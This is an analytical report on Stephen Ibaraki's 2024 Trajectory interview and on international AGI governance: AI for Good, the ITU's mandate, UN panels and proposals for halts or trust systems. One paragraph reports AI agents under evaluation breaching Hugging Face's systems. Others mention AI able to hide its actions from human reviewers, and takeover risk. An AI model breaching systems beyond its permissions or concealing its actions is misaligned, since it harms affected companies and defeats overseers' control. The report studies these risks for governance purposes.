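# Stephen Ibaraki's conversations with Dan Faggella on governing advanced AI

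## Who Ibaraki and Faggella are, and what they recorded

Stephen Ibaraki is a Canadian venture capitalist who helped start AI for Good, a programme of summits and projects. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, uses the programme to promote applications of AI that serve the UN's development goals. Dan Faggella is a market researcher and podcaster. On 13 December 2024 he released an interview with Ibaraki on The Trajectory, a podcast about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people can do. They discussed AGI governance, the rules, institutions and agreements meant to steer how people build and use such systems. Ibaraki had worked for years with the ITU, which can convene governments, companies and researchers but cannot oblige any of them to limit what they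 do with AI.

### Ibaraki's career

Ibaraki chairs REDDS Capital, a venture capital firm, and is a past president of the Canadian Information Processing Society (CIPS), a professional body for computing workers. He has also worked as a teacher, consultant, industry analyst and technology writer. The most detailed profile of him is ITU's *Stephen Ibaraki*, a biography on the agency's website. It reads as his own text, so its larger statements are best taken as his own claims. He claims more than 100 top executive roles and "100+ global engagements guiding and impacting $10+ Trillion in sustainable investments", without explaining how the sum was calculated. The plainer entries include a past chairmanship of the practitioner board at the Association for Computing Machinery, a large society of computer scientists, the founding chair of an industry council at the International Federation for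 Information Processing, and 14 Microsoft awards for work with technical communities.

Posts like these bring contacts more than authority, and contacts seem to be a large part of what Ibaraki offered the ITU. A CIPS profile quotes the host of a private meeting of chief executives in January 2017 telling the audience that many of them were there because of Ibaraki's connections. The host added that Ibaraki was then organising the AI for Good summit with the ITU and XPRIZE, a foundation that runs prize competitions.

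Dave O'Leary's June 2017 article in IT World Canada, *The summit of AI for social good*, gives a fuller account of how Ibaraki came to do so. O'Leary traces Ibaraki's interest in AI to software Ibaraki developed for Atomic Energy of Canada in the 1980s. He writes that Ibaraki brought AI into a UN review of digital development in July 2015, and that October arranged a briefing on AI and big data for the technology heads of UN agencies. Ibaraki met the ITU in May 2016 to talk about AI and the development goals. Later he introduced the agency to the team behind the IBM Watson AI XPRIZE, a $5 million competition for using AI on large social problems.

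O'Leary was a founding managing partner of REDDS, which makes him Ibaraki's business partner, and his article is promotional. He describes the first summit as "meaningfully impacting 7.2 billion" people, roughly everyone then alive. ITU's official report, *AI for Good Global Summit* (2017), lists 500 participants and press coverage that reached 100 million people. The dates and meetings in O'Leary's article may well be right, but he is not an independent source.

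### Who founded AI for Good

In the notes to the episode, The Trajectory's *Stephen Ibaraki* (2024), Faggella introduces his guest as "the Founder" of AI for Good, a title Ibaraki also uses in his ITU biography. The ITU's own history of the programme, in AI for Good's *About us*, names no individual founder. It states that the agency established the programme in 2017 and that the "spark" was its collaboration with the IBM Watson AI XPRIZE. The staff biographies below that history do describe Frederic Werner, the ITU official who runs the programme's strategy and operations, as "a co-creator" of the summit. In an article that the ITU published, XPRIZE describes the summit as a joint creation of the two organisations.

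Committee lists from the time show more clearly who did what. ITU's *Steering Committee*, an undated page evidently from the 2017 summit, lists three members: Ibaraki, Amir Banifatemi, who led the AI prize at XPRIZE, and Reinhard Scholl, deputy director of the ITU's standardization bureau. Ibaraki also chaired the outreach committee. Below him the ITU listed four "Founders and Deputy Chairmen", including Scholl, Neil Sahota of IBM, and Elim Kay, another of Ibaraki's partners at REDDS. The heading doesn't make clear whether they founded the committee or the summit. By the 2018 summit, according to ITU's *Committees*, the steering group was Scholl, Banifatemi and Werner. Ibaraki had moved to the programme committee, where he sat with the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Gary Marcus, and had stayed on the outreach committee.

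Others have since received similar credit. Stanford Law School's biography *Neil Sahota* calls Sahota a cofounder of the initiative, and GZERO's *How AI for Good is tackling the digital divide* calls Werner a "co-founder" of the summit. Accounts also differ on how XPRIZE and the ITU met. AI Commons places the decisive meeting between their leaders in early 2016, while O'Leary's dates put Ibaraki's introduction some time after May of that year. If the earlier date is right, the partnership did not begin with Ibaraki, but neither account is precise enough to settle the matter.

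Calling Ibaraki the summit's "founder" therefore overstates his role. Two organisations set up the summit, and he was the only member of its first, three-person steering committee who worked for neither. "Co-founder" would be fair on that evidence, provided Banifatemi, Scholl, Werner and Sahota are called co-founders too.

### How AI for Good works

The first summit met in Geneva from 7 to 9 June 2017. ITU's programme, *AI for Good Global Summit* (2017), lists Ibaraki as moderator of the welcome session. Most of the discussion covered particular uses of AI, such as detecting cancer, monitoring crops by satellite and warning hospitals of sepsis before it sets in. When speakers mentioned general intelligence, they mostly described it as remote. According to ITU's report, Gary Marcus told the delegates that strong AI was not nearly as close as many believed, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio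 called human-level AI "very, very far" off.

The ITU still organises the programme, now with more than 50 other UN bodies as partners and the Swiss government as co-convener. The summit is annual, and online sessions have run all year round since March 2020. AI for Good counts over 37,000 active contributors in more than 180 countries. According to the newer version of AI for Good's *About us*, its current work between summits includes a "Lab" that helps countries assess how ready they are for AI, free courses from a coalition of partners, a competition that supports start-ups, and robot-building by school-age teams. Joint projects with other agencies cover health, natural disasters and farming.

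Governance has taken up more of the summit in recent years. At the 2025 meeting, ministers held an AI Governance Dialogue, and the ITU and its partners opened a database of AI standards, according to ITU's *Year in review 2025* (2025). In July 2026 the summit and a companion forum on digital development drew over 12,000 people from 177 countries, according to the ITU press release *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026). In the same release, ITU announced a new Global Commission, led by Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, and Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce. It also announced a new focus group on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), which is to draw up frameworks for digital identity and accountable behaviour.

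Such a group's influence depends on the ITU's powers. The agency dates from 1865 and has 194 member states, along with more than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations. It coordinates the use of radio frequencies and satellite orbits and sets technical standards. These standards, called Recommendations, are not binding, but the ITU says operators generally follow them because they are of high quality and guarantee that networks can connect. A focus group's texts are not standards, and can become Recommendations only if one of the agency's permanent study groups takes them up. The incentive to comply may also be weaker for AI. A telephone company that ignores the standards risks being cut off from other networks, but a company that ignored a standard on the behaviour of its AI agents could go on selling them unless customers or national regulators insisted on compliance.

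The agency's mandate on AI is also narrow. It comes from *Resolution 214* (2022), which member states adopted in Bucharest at the Plenipotentiary Conference, the ITU's highest decision-making body. The resolution directs the ITU to continue work on AI "related to telecommunications/ICTs" (information and communication technologies) through studies, information-sharing and training. It includes AI for Good as a way to work with other UN agencies on applications for sustainable development. It gives the ITU no authority to inspect an AI system, license a developer or forbid a training run.

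CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU "Artificial Intelligence" Resolution* describes a US proposal to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in the resolution, delete references to shared concerns and prohibit ITU work in support of AI governance, regulation and ethics. The next Plenipotentiary Conference met in Doha in November 2026, with 179 member states. Gibson (2026) reports in *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* that they agreed to promote secure and interoperable use of AI, support international standards and help developing countries build skills. She does not list controls on the development of advanced AI among the priorities, or say what happened to the US proposal.

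### Faggella's two podcasts

Faggella runs Emerj, a research firm that studies how companies use AI, and he hosts two podcasts with very different purposes. The older one, Emerj's *The AI in Business Podcast*, is for business leaders without a technical background. Each week, Faggella or a colleague interviews an executive about where AI can save or earn money. An occasional series within it, AI Futures, looks further ahead. A search found no episode of the show with Ibaraki, but it did not cover the full feed.

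Faggella announced The Trajectory on Emerj's site as a series on the "realpolitik" of AGI. In *Introducing 'The Trajectory'*, the first question he set for the series was who the powerful players in AGI are and what incentives they have. His other concern is what should come after humanity. He expects AGI, and the merging of people with machines, to carry life well beyond its human form, and he asks guests what would make a "worthy successor", his term for a posthuman intelligence good enough to deserve to steer the future. This is an unusual frame for a guest from UN summits, where discussion is usually about how AI can serve people alive now.

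### The December 2024 episode

The 50-minute interview with Ibaraki is called "The Beginning of AGI Global Coordination". It is the third episode of AGI Governance, a series within The Trajectory on the aims, means and practical form of governing AGI. The eighth episode, "Industry First, Regulators Later", is an interview with Craig Mundie, a former senior executive at Microsoft.

Faggella built the series around four questions, which The Trajectory lists as follows:

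1. How important is AGI governance now, on a scale of 1 to 10?
2. What should AGI governance attempt to do?
3. What might it look like in practice?
4. What should innovators and regulators do now?

The fixed list of questions lets listeners compare guests, and it separates issues that are easily conflated in talk of "global coordination". A guest can rate governance a 10 for importance and still want nothing stronger than regular meetings, or want a treaty but think it too early to draft one. The third question is the hard one for a guest associated with AI for Good, because in practice the programme has answered it by convening people, training them and writing voluntary standards. The episode's notes also point to AI for Good's website and to an essay by Faggella on the international governance of AI.

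Faggella published the conversation as video and audio, with an article on his own site. The description here is based only on the episode's published show notes, and no transcript was found.

Those notes use "AGI" without defining it, and existing definitions differ enough to change the answers. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, from the research group Forethought, defines it as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks that people can do, at any level of expertise, and more cheaply than the people who now do them. Forethought concedes that others mean much less by the term. The Millennium Project's *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023) leaves cost out of its definition and describes AGI as a general-purpose AI that can learn, edit its own code and act autonomously on new and complex problems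 about as well as people could, or better. A system that did every paid job more cheaply than people but could not edit its own code would meet the first definition but not the second.

In March 2026, Ibaraki spoke at an event of YPO, a network of chief executives. He argued that AGI is a spectrum and that the world is already moving along it, with the meaning of "general" shifting as systems improve, according to YPO's summary of the talk, *Stephen Ibaraki (Part 2): AGI Might Be Already Here* (2026). He may or may not have put it that way to Faggella 15 months earlier. If no single moment marks the arrival of AGI, governments can't set an agreement to take effect on that day. They would have to choose another trigger, such as a measured capability or an amount of computing power, or start with the systems they already have.

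## International coordination and the roles of the UN, governments and industry

### Ibaraki's position on governance

The published notes to Ibaraki's episode list Faggella's four questions but none of the answers, so Ibaraki's position has to come from what he said elsewhere. The most useful source is *From Frontier Tech to Real-World Impact*, a 2026 interview on IEEE TEMS Radio, a podcast of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body for engineers. The podcast's producers published a summary of the interview in their own words.

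In the IEEE summary, Ibaraki treated AI adoption as urgent. He wanted chief executives to start using AI personally every day in 2026 and to shorten their planning cycles to 90 days. He said that 88% of organisations use AI but fewer than 40% can show a measurable result, and he blamed the gap on a failure of leadership. He did not rate the importance of AGI governance in the summary, and his views on adoption are consistent with either a low or a high rating.

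Ibaraki is more definite about what governance should aim for. He thinks every system of governance should at least require a "human in the loop", which usually means that a person reviews what an AI system proposes, or can overrule it, before the result takes effect. He is confident in this rule because three very different organisations, the IEEE, UNESCO (the UN's education, science and culture agency) and Microsoft, have all arrived at it. If engineers, a UN agency and a large company already agree, some coordination can go ahead without a treaty.

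Agreement at this level commits the parties to little, though. A hospital where a doctor approves every diagnosis has a human in the loop, but on a loose reading, so does a company where one employee skims the logs of a thousand AI agents. The three organisations could all endorse the principle and still disagree about which decisions need a person, how much time that person should get, and who can switch the system off. The principle also covers only how people use an existing system, not whether anyone should build a more powerful one, which is the question that divides Faggella's guests most sharply.

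According to the IEEE summary, Ibaraki worked weekly with the ITU's leadership for over a year before the 2017 summit and found speakers, sponsors and funding largely through his own network. This is an example of governance through convening, and private contacts and money made much of it possible. It doesn't show that he thinks convening is enough to govern AGI.

His advice on what to do now is nearly all for companies. He advises builders to stop overcomplicating things they can't control, read about the newest research daily and combine ideas freely. He advises engineering managers to follow technical news closely enough to catch early signals that most leaders miss. None of this would require a company to delay a model or give up a product, and the summary includes no request to the UN or to national regulators. This may be because the podcast is for people who manage engineering projects.

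### Faggella's proposal for a global body

Faggella wants far more than a shared principle. In his undated Emerj essay, *The International Governance of AI*, he argues that people and states act in their own interest, and that an arms race is the default with any powerful new technology. He expected very powerful AI, and technology for enhancing human minds, around 2040 to 2060, and thought a war in that period could end humanity. He thinks the race would by default be mostly between the United States and China, and that only a deliberate global effort is likely to prevent open conflict.

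He gives the global body two jobs. The first, "steering", is to keep an up-to-date map of the futures humanity might move towards, with the support of the public and of national leaders. The body would set distant goals and work back from them to the policies and norms needed over the next few decades. The second job is "transparency", for which the body would set standards for lawful development and a global task force would detect and deter stockpiling, aggression and reckless work. The task force couldn't find hidden projects without access to laboratories and data centres, so this job would need powers that the ITU has never had.

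Faggella raises most of the objections himself. He writes that agreement on humanity's goals is probably impossible, and that the technology may move faster than any bureaucracy. AI is also "just code", which he says may make it impossible to govern openly, and united governance might not even be possible without a war first. He proposes accepting that everyone is selfish and looking for an international order that "hedges directly against selfish motives", but he doesn't explain how it would do this. Selfish states would need a reason to admit inspectors, and fear could be one. A government that expects to lose the race, or expects everyone to lose the war, gains from a mutual limit, but only if it can check that the other side is keeping to it.

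Irakli Beridze, who directs the centre for AI and robotics at UNICRI, the UN's institute for research on crime and justice, thinks arms control is a poor model for such checks on AI. In the notes to his episode of The Trajectory, *Can the UN Help with Global AGI Governance?*, he contrasts AI with chemical weapons, which were narrow, outdated and eventually unwanted, so governments could give them up without losing much. Advanced AI is general-purpose and improving quickly, and everyone wants it, so a government that accepts limits on it may also give up medical research and economic growth. Beridze concludes that governing AI is both harder and more urgent than governing chemical weapons was. The notes do not include his view of how much the UN could achieve.

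One way around the difficulty is to begin with measures that require little of states. The Millennium Project's *AGI governance* (2025) contains four proposals for the UN: an observatory to track progress and give early warnings, a system for certifying AGI as secure and trustworthy, a framework convention, and a feasibility study for a UN agency. The observatory would mostly need information. The convention would set shared objectives, and flexible protocols would deal with particular risks. Getting from convening to binding agreement takes gradual steps like these, and the hard one is moving from sharing information to accepting limits.

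### Mundie's trust system and the case for a halt

The notes to Craig Mundie's episode of The Trajectory, *Co-Evolution with AI*, describe governance that could emerge from the bottom up, through commercial pressure and collaboration between companies in different countries. Mundie is less hostile to government than the episode's subtitle, "Industry First, Regulators Later", suggests. In a 2025 radio interview, Marketplace's *Reimagining the long-term alignment of human and AI advancements*, he said that the governments furthest ahead in AI would have to agree on how to control it. He cited nuclear weapons as a precedent, because the powers that built them came to see that letting them spread made it hard to keep track of what others might do. In the 3 Takeaways podcast episode *AI Will Transform the World*, he rejected leaving each developer to set its own rules as best it can. He said society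 has to turn its wishes into a requirement on how AI behaves.

In Mundie's plan, industry would mainly help build a "trust architecture", a common system for governing AI and for letting people and countries trust one another's use of it. An AI would adjudicate, because he doesn't believe guidelines written by people will be enough for machines that know more than any group of people. He told Marketplace that he and others had built prototypes. Companies and countries that joined could trust one another's systems and connect them. Anyone who stayed out would be easy to identify, and governments and markets could then pressure them.

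Under the plan, AI developers would comply for the same reason telephone companies follow the ITU's standards, to avoid being cut off. But that threat works only if outsiders need what the members have. A company with the most capable model, or a government that wants one for its army, might manage alone. Whoever trained the adjudicator would also have influence over everyone else's systems, and it is hard to imagine the US or China letting the other have it. Mundie concedes that using AI to govern AI "leads you to a whole other set of questions".

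Connor Leahy, the founder and chief executive of the AI company Conjecture, appeared in the same series, The Trajectory, in an episode titled *Slamming the Brakes on the AGI Arms Race*. The notes don't include his reasoning. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI, make a detailed case for a halt, though it shouldn't be read as Leahy's own. They propose an international agreement to prevent the premature development of superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and stop dangerous research until development could proceed without risking extinction, geopolitical instability or misuse. People could keep using today's safe applications. Verification is central to the plan because the parties don't trust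 each other.

Mundie told Marketplace that shutting AI down is "a lost cause" unless every actor can be shown to have stopped. But his own plan wouldn't stop all uncontrolled work either. He hopes that pressure on outsiders would "at least try to slow down" such work, and if an imperfect slowdown is worth having under his plan, it isn't obvious why it would be worthless under MIRI's. He could reply that someone who cheated during a halt would have no rivals, while under his plan the countries that kept the rules would have powerful AI to defend themselves. That reply is reasonable if those countries can control what they build, but MIRI's proposal rests on the fear that they can't.

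### The UN panel and the Geneva Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies that allow a test of what convening can do. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 experts from all regions, assesses evidence. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society discuss that evidence at the annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025), an analysis from the following month by the London think tank Chatham House, describes both bodies as deliberately cautious and identifies three weaknesses: a shortage of money, rivalry between the United States and China, and no means of enforcement.

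The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, after three months' work. It covers seven areas, including security, the economy, human rights and child safety. According to *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, the panel said that governments need evidence to govern AI, but that once the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, added that science can't currently guarantee that more capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm.

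In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI examined a case in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel concluded that stopping the incident was no assurance that people would keep control of more capable agents. This matters for Ibaraki's floor, because a human in the loop offers little protection against a system that can hide what it is doing.

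The panel also has to satisfy both scientists and governments. Tony Oweke, who once negotiated on AI for 134 developing countries, explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments need assessments that take account of politics, while scientists need freedom from politics to be credible. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, thinks the panel's first report is already weakened by its attempt to seem neutral. The report's definition of AI, which all 40 experts agreed on, leaves out the people who design and train the systems, and he fears that policies based on it will overlook them too. That would matter for any attempt to restrain AI, because restraint depends on people following the rules.

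The first Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, during the week of the AI for Good summit. Human oversight, the principle Ibaraki emphasises, was grouped with human rights as one of four priorities, according to 每经网's *首届全球人工智能治理对话在日内瓦举行* (2026), a Chinese news report from the opening day. The other three were AI's opportunities and effects, gaps in access and skills, and safe and trustworthy AI. The report put expected attendance at about 1,500. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), written by three legal scholars for EJIL: Talk!, later reported more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states.

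The same scholars compared the delegations' statements. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in international human rights law. Statements from the Group of 77 and China (a bloc of developing countries), Japan and Türkiye did not mention human rights. Many participants wanted some coordination of regulation, but they said very little about which forum should keep AI development from endangering peace or security. The scholars found one recurring theme that could lead to real commitments: universal access to AI, along with the ability to set conditions on that access.

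In his essay, Faggella expected most smaller nations to try to be regulators, but in Geneva many of them asked for the technology. 王 and 陈 (2026), in *国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系*, report that Song Haitao, a Chinese member of the panel, said developing countries lack the capacity to assess AI, audit its security and set standards. Song recommended open-source AI, which these countries could adapt to local needs. Wider access may be fair, and countries that can test AI themselves will make better partners in any agreement. But open models also put capable systems in more hands, which would make a halt, or even the transparency Faggella proposes, harder to enforce.

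The meeting also did not settle what should come next. At the opening, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global governance mechanism and said any future agreement must be "worthy of global trust", according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). Neither Xinhua nor the legal scholars report that any government or company agreed to refrain from anything it would otherwise have done.

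The United States and China, the two countries that matter most to any limit, also have their own ideas about where coordination should happen. At a UN meeting in September 2025, US delegate Michael Kratsios said his country "totally" rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. China took part in the Dialogue, but ten days after it closed, a separate high-level meeting on global AI governance in Shanghai produced its own text, the *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World AI Conference* (Xinhua, 2026).

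So far, UN meetings have produced shared evidence and a regular schedule, but no visible restraint. Attendance is little evidence for or against a willingness to hold back. Faggella expects the nations and companies that pursue AGI to want to "appear virtuous and benevolent", and a UN conference is a good place to do that. Defenders of these meetings can fairly answer that two days in July could not be expected to end a race, and that governments have to meet many times before they sign anything. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026), from the NYU Center on International Cooperation, for example, proposes a step-by-step roadmap for the annual meetings.

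The next session, in New York in May 2027, will be a better test. The conveners' case would be stronger if the United States and China, or their leading AI companies, agreed to report serious incidents on common terms or let outsiders examine new models, and cited the panel's work as a reason. The sceptics' case would be stronger if the session only led to another call for inclusion and development continued as before.

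### Whether industry or governments should move first

The main argument for letting industry go first is speed. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* describes technical progress as taking months and policy progress as taking years. Companies also know their systems better than any ministry does. Ibaraki's recorded statements fit this approach because he cites Microsoft's framework alongside those of a UN agency and a professional body, and directs his practical advice to executives and engineers, though he doesn't say in them that governments should wait.

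Industry's speed helps less when a rule is expensive to follow. A company that delays a profitable model on its own gives its rivals time to catch up, so voluntary rules tend to last only while they cost little. On 3 Takeaways, Mundie allows for this by wanting society to impose requirements rather than trust each developer's best efforts. Industry can plausibly go first in designing tests and connecting systems, but it is much less likely to be the first to give up an advantage.

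Some industry leaders want a government to take the lead, though not necessarily through the UN. On 2 July 2026, days before the Dialogue, Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed in the Financial Times a US-led forum of governments, independent experts and others. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, a commentary from the National University of Singapore, welcomed this as better than leaving each country to improvise, but objected that Altman had left out the UN. A smaller forum could decide faster, but it would give most of the world no say, and China would have little reason to accept rules from a US-led body.

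MIRI's proposal puts the two governments first because it depends on limits that rival companies could not be expected to keep voluntarily, and on each side being able to check the other. The obstacle is political. Kratsios rejected control by international bodies, which leaves room for a deal between the two governments, but his statement hardly suggests that his government is eager to accept limits.

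In the notes to another episode of The Trajectory, *A Multi-Pronged Approach to Pre-AGI Coordination*, Xue Lan, a Chinese scholar of public policy, takes a middle position. He describes governance as an adaptive network in which the UN sets frameworks among nations, while companies, safety institutes and industry associations do much of the remaining work. This is probably closest to what already exists. Its weakness is that when many bodies share responsibility, each can leave difficult decisions to another.

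What companies and governments do, and in what order, could still settle much of this dispute. Mundie's side would have a stronger case if competing American and Chinese companies adopted a common safety check and refused to connect to systems that failed it, before any law required them to. The case for governments moving first would be stronger if companies abandoned such a scheme as soon as one of them could profit by leaving, or if the United States and China agreed on a limit they could verify and their companies kept to it even when it hurt their business.

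## Ibaraki's outlook on AI's long-term course

The published notes to the December 2024 episode contain no forecast by Ibaraki, so whatever he told Faggella about where AI is heading is only on the recording. His closest statement in time is a three-minute talk from 2025, which YPO, his chief executives' network, describes in *Approaching the AI Inflection Point*. In the talk, he expected a turning point within five years that would "upend the world as we know it". He listed personalised medicine among the opportunities, and autonomous weapons and an AI takeover among the risks. He also cited people who call for regulation, including the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. So he treats loss of control as a real danger, although he is optimistic overall.

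### AGI as a spectrum

In the March talk that YPO's *AGI Might Be Already Here* (2026) summarises, Ibaraki called AGI a spectrum, with no single "switch moment". Much of this is right, since AI systems have gained abilities unevenly, and people tend to stop calling a task a sign of general intelligence once a machine can do it. Some definitions also allow for degrees. OpenAI (2024) defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work", and a system can be closer to or further from that threshold.

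Stricter definitions of AGI set a threshold for reaching it. Panellists whose discussion appears in Digital Watch's *Artificial General Intelligence and the Future of Responsible Governance* (2026) broadly agreed that AGI could do any human task at a professional level. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, says AGI must have the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed testing whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. In October 2026 the Free Press Journal reported that he expected AGI within two to three years, so by his definition it isn't here yet.

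Kinas (2026) summarised eight interviews with AI leaders and thinkers from that January and listed what they thought AI still lacked: continual learning, long-horizon planning, models of how the world works, and robustness. AI agents have become much better at long tasks since then, so parts of the list may be out of date. But a system with even one real gap would still fail Hassabis's test.

Gradual progress along a spectrum can have sudden effects when it reaches the end. Suppose an AI can do nine-tenths of an accountant's job. The firm still needs the accountant, who may even become more valuable because the rest of the work can't be finished without the remaining tenth. Once the AI improves slightly and can do that tenth too, the firm no longer needs the accountant, who loses all bargaining power. People could lose control of AI just as suddenly, because they keep a veto over it for as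 long as it can't run its own data centres or repair its own hardware. Ibaraki's picture of steady movement describes the growth of abilities well, but it could lead his audience to expect equally steady consequences.

### The S11 technologies

On IEEE TEMS Radio in 2026, Ibaraki presented "S11", his list of 11 converging technologies to monitor until 2028. The published summary names six of them:

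- zettascale computing, meaning machines that perform about 10²¹ operations a second, a thousand times as many as an exascale supercomputer
- 6G, the generation of mobile networks after 5G
- quantum utility, roughly the point at which quantum computers become good enough for practical work
- autonomous AI scientists, which would plan and interpret research without a person directing each step
- biomedical rejuvenation, or treatments meant to reverse effects of ageing
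- an "energy flywheel" that underpins all the others

His earlier lists suggest what some of the other five might be. In a March 2021 interview, *He teaches governments and leaders to use AI* (Andersen, 2021), he spoke of the "confluence" of 5G and 6G, cloud computing, AI, robotics, quantum computing, three-dimensional chips and the Internet of Things (networked everyday objects). In the 2025 talk, he added brain-machine interfaces.

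In YPO's *The Unicorn Myth Exposed* (2026), Ibaraki compares AI as a whole to a flywheel, a heavy wheel that stores energy and keeps turning once set in motion. He denies that AI is a bubble, arguing that better computing and tools lead to more capable systems, which then spread through every sector. The S11 items fit together in much the same way. More energy runs more computers, the computers train better AI, and AI scientists design better chips, medicines and power sources, which support more computing. This reading of the S11 items is a reconstruction from short summaries, but it is the most natural one for a list with energy at its base.

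In 2025 Ibaraki called the resulting pace "double exponential". Ordinary exponential growth doubles a quantity at regular intervals (2, 4, 8, 16, 32), while in double exponential growth the exponent also grows exponentially (for example, 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536). The YPO summary includes no measure that grows this way, so the phrase is better read as a claim that progress is speeding up than as a mathematical forecast.

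A loop of this kind can run only as fast as its slowest part. An AI scientist might propose a thousand rejuvenation drugs in a day, but doctors would need years to learn whether one of them keeps people healthy for longer. Power stations also take time to build. Quantum computing may arrive too late for his 2028 horizon. IBM, which sells quantum computers and has little reason to be pessimistic about them, expects practically useful ones to shape technology after 2028, according to its *A distributed platform enables hybrid computing*, updated in March 2026.

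Other forecasters make similar arguments. The World Economic Forum's *Technology Convergence Report* (2025) describes eight fields, including AI, robotics, engineering biology and new sources of energy, that create more value together than any could alone. Hassabis puts more weight on AI. In a conversation that McDowell (2026) describes, he recalled that his company's original plan was to solve intelligence and then use it "to solve everything else". This difference matters for governance because no single group controls the whole process if AI is one of 11 roughly equal forces, but if AI drives the other 10, whoever controls the best AI has power over all of them.

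### How his earlier forecasts have fared

Ibaraki has argued along these lines for years. His CIPS profile quotes a 2019 interview in which he said that "hyper-automation" had never before come together with "hyper-innovation". In May 2020 he discussed his vision for 2030 on the podcast episode *Think Cycles of 10 Months, Not Years, for an Incredible Future*. The title contains the main advice, to plan for change in months, but the published description contains no checkable prediction.

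Ibaraki made a more specific forecast in *Digital transformation accelerated in a post-COVID world*, an article from about the same time. He wrote that the pandemic was pushing the world into "Society 5.0", a Japanese term for a society built around digital systems, in three years instead of ten, or by 2023. Companies did take up digital tools quickly, as he expected, but he was too early on the effects. By the figures he gave IEEE TEMS Radio in 2026, fewer than 40% of organisations could show a measurable result from AI.

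He also wrote that the digital healthcare expected by 2030 was "happening now", with telemedicine, robots that delivered supplies and disinfected rooms, and AI in vaccine development. The claim about telemedicine has held up best, since remote appointments outlasted the pandemic. A working technology such as a robot can still be years from ordinary use. At a YPO panel that Ibaraki moderated in Sydney, James Peng of the driverless-car company Pony.ai said that people give too much credit to the first breakthrough. The hard part, according to YPO (2026), is going "from one to 10, or from 10 to 100".

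Other forecasts are too loose to test. In 2021 he told Andersen that the next ten years would bring more change than the past 10,000. AI has since advanced faster than most people expected, but those 10,000 years include the first cities, the invention of writing and most of the spread of farming. The dates he gives for turning points also shift. According to the announcement of an April 2020 talk, reproduced in his CIPS profile, the next six months would determine the future of the world. In 2025 he put the great inflection up to five years away. He deserves credit for expecting rapid change, but his dates are a poor basis for planning.

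### From convergence to abundance

According to YPO's summary of the March 2026 talk, Ibaraki thinks convergence may push the world towards greater abundance "if leaders stay adaptive and informed". Written out in full, the argument needs five steps:

1. Several powerful technologies are maturing at the same time.
2. They speed one another up.
3. As a result, intelligence, energy and medical care become much cheaper to provide.
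4. Leaders adapt fast enough to put the technologies to use.
5. People in general therefore have more of what they need.

The first step is easy to accept, and the second is at least partly true, since AI already helps researchers in other fields. On the third, Scott Farquhar, co-founder of the software company Atlassian, told Ibaraki's Sydney panel that the price of intelligence is heading towards "the cost of power". Singularity describes a summit where Peter Diamandis, a well-known advocate of abundance, made almost the same point when he spoke of "turning watts into wisdom". But Farquhar also advised leaders to look for whatever becomes hard when intelligence is cheap. Cheap intelligence doesn't make land, minerals or permission to build plentiful, and their owners could keep much of the gain.

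Step 4 can even work against step 5. A contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's *The Essays–Chapter 5* argues that when people adapt unevenly, early adapters gain productivity and bargaining power while others lose entry-level jobs, and that the gap widens unless somebody intervenes. The 1,100 chief executives at the Sydney conference are likely to be among the early adapters. If they all follow Ibaraki's advice, their companies may prosper while the abundance never reaches the people they have stopped employing. Another essay from Imagining the Digital Future extends the worry to whole countries, since a few nations, companies or elite groups could monopolize intelligence.

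Ibaraki cares who benefits from AI. He told Andersen that AI for Good began with the question of how technology could serve the UN's development goals while ensuring "inclusion and diversity", and gave the use of satellites to improve food security as an example. In November 2020 he spoke on a Canadian panel about data trusts, bodies that manage data on behalf of the people it concerns. In a description reproduced in his CIPS profile, the organisers warned that a few large technology companies were shutting citizens out of the value of their data. Data trusts are a serious answer to part of the problem, but the largest gains from advanced AI may go to whoever owns the computers and the models. Sharing those gains would take something like taxes or public ownership, and he proposes neither in these statements.

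The argument also assumes that people stay in charge. To ensure this, Ibaraki wants a human in the loop, which he considers the minimum for any system of governance. Peng made the same demand in Sydney for industries where mistakes can kill. But this is hard to reconcile with S11, because autonomous AI scientists are valuable when they don't wait for a person at every step, and each approval slows the flywheel down. Companies that plan in 90-day cycles, as Ibaraki advises, would be under pressure to reduce human review to a formality. He could answer that people need to approve only the important decisions, such as whether to test a drug on patients. That is probably the best version of his position, but it still requires people who understand the research well enough to refuse approval.

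Some researchers doubt that good leadership would be enough. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, says in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* that nobody has proposed an especially plausible path on which AGI arrives and human interests are still respected. One reason to take this seriously is that governments and companies look after people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If machines could fill those roles, leaders would have less reason to share any abundance AI produced.

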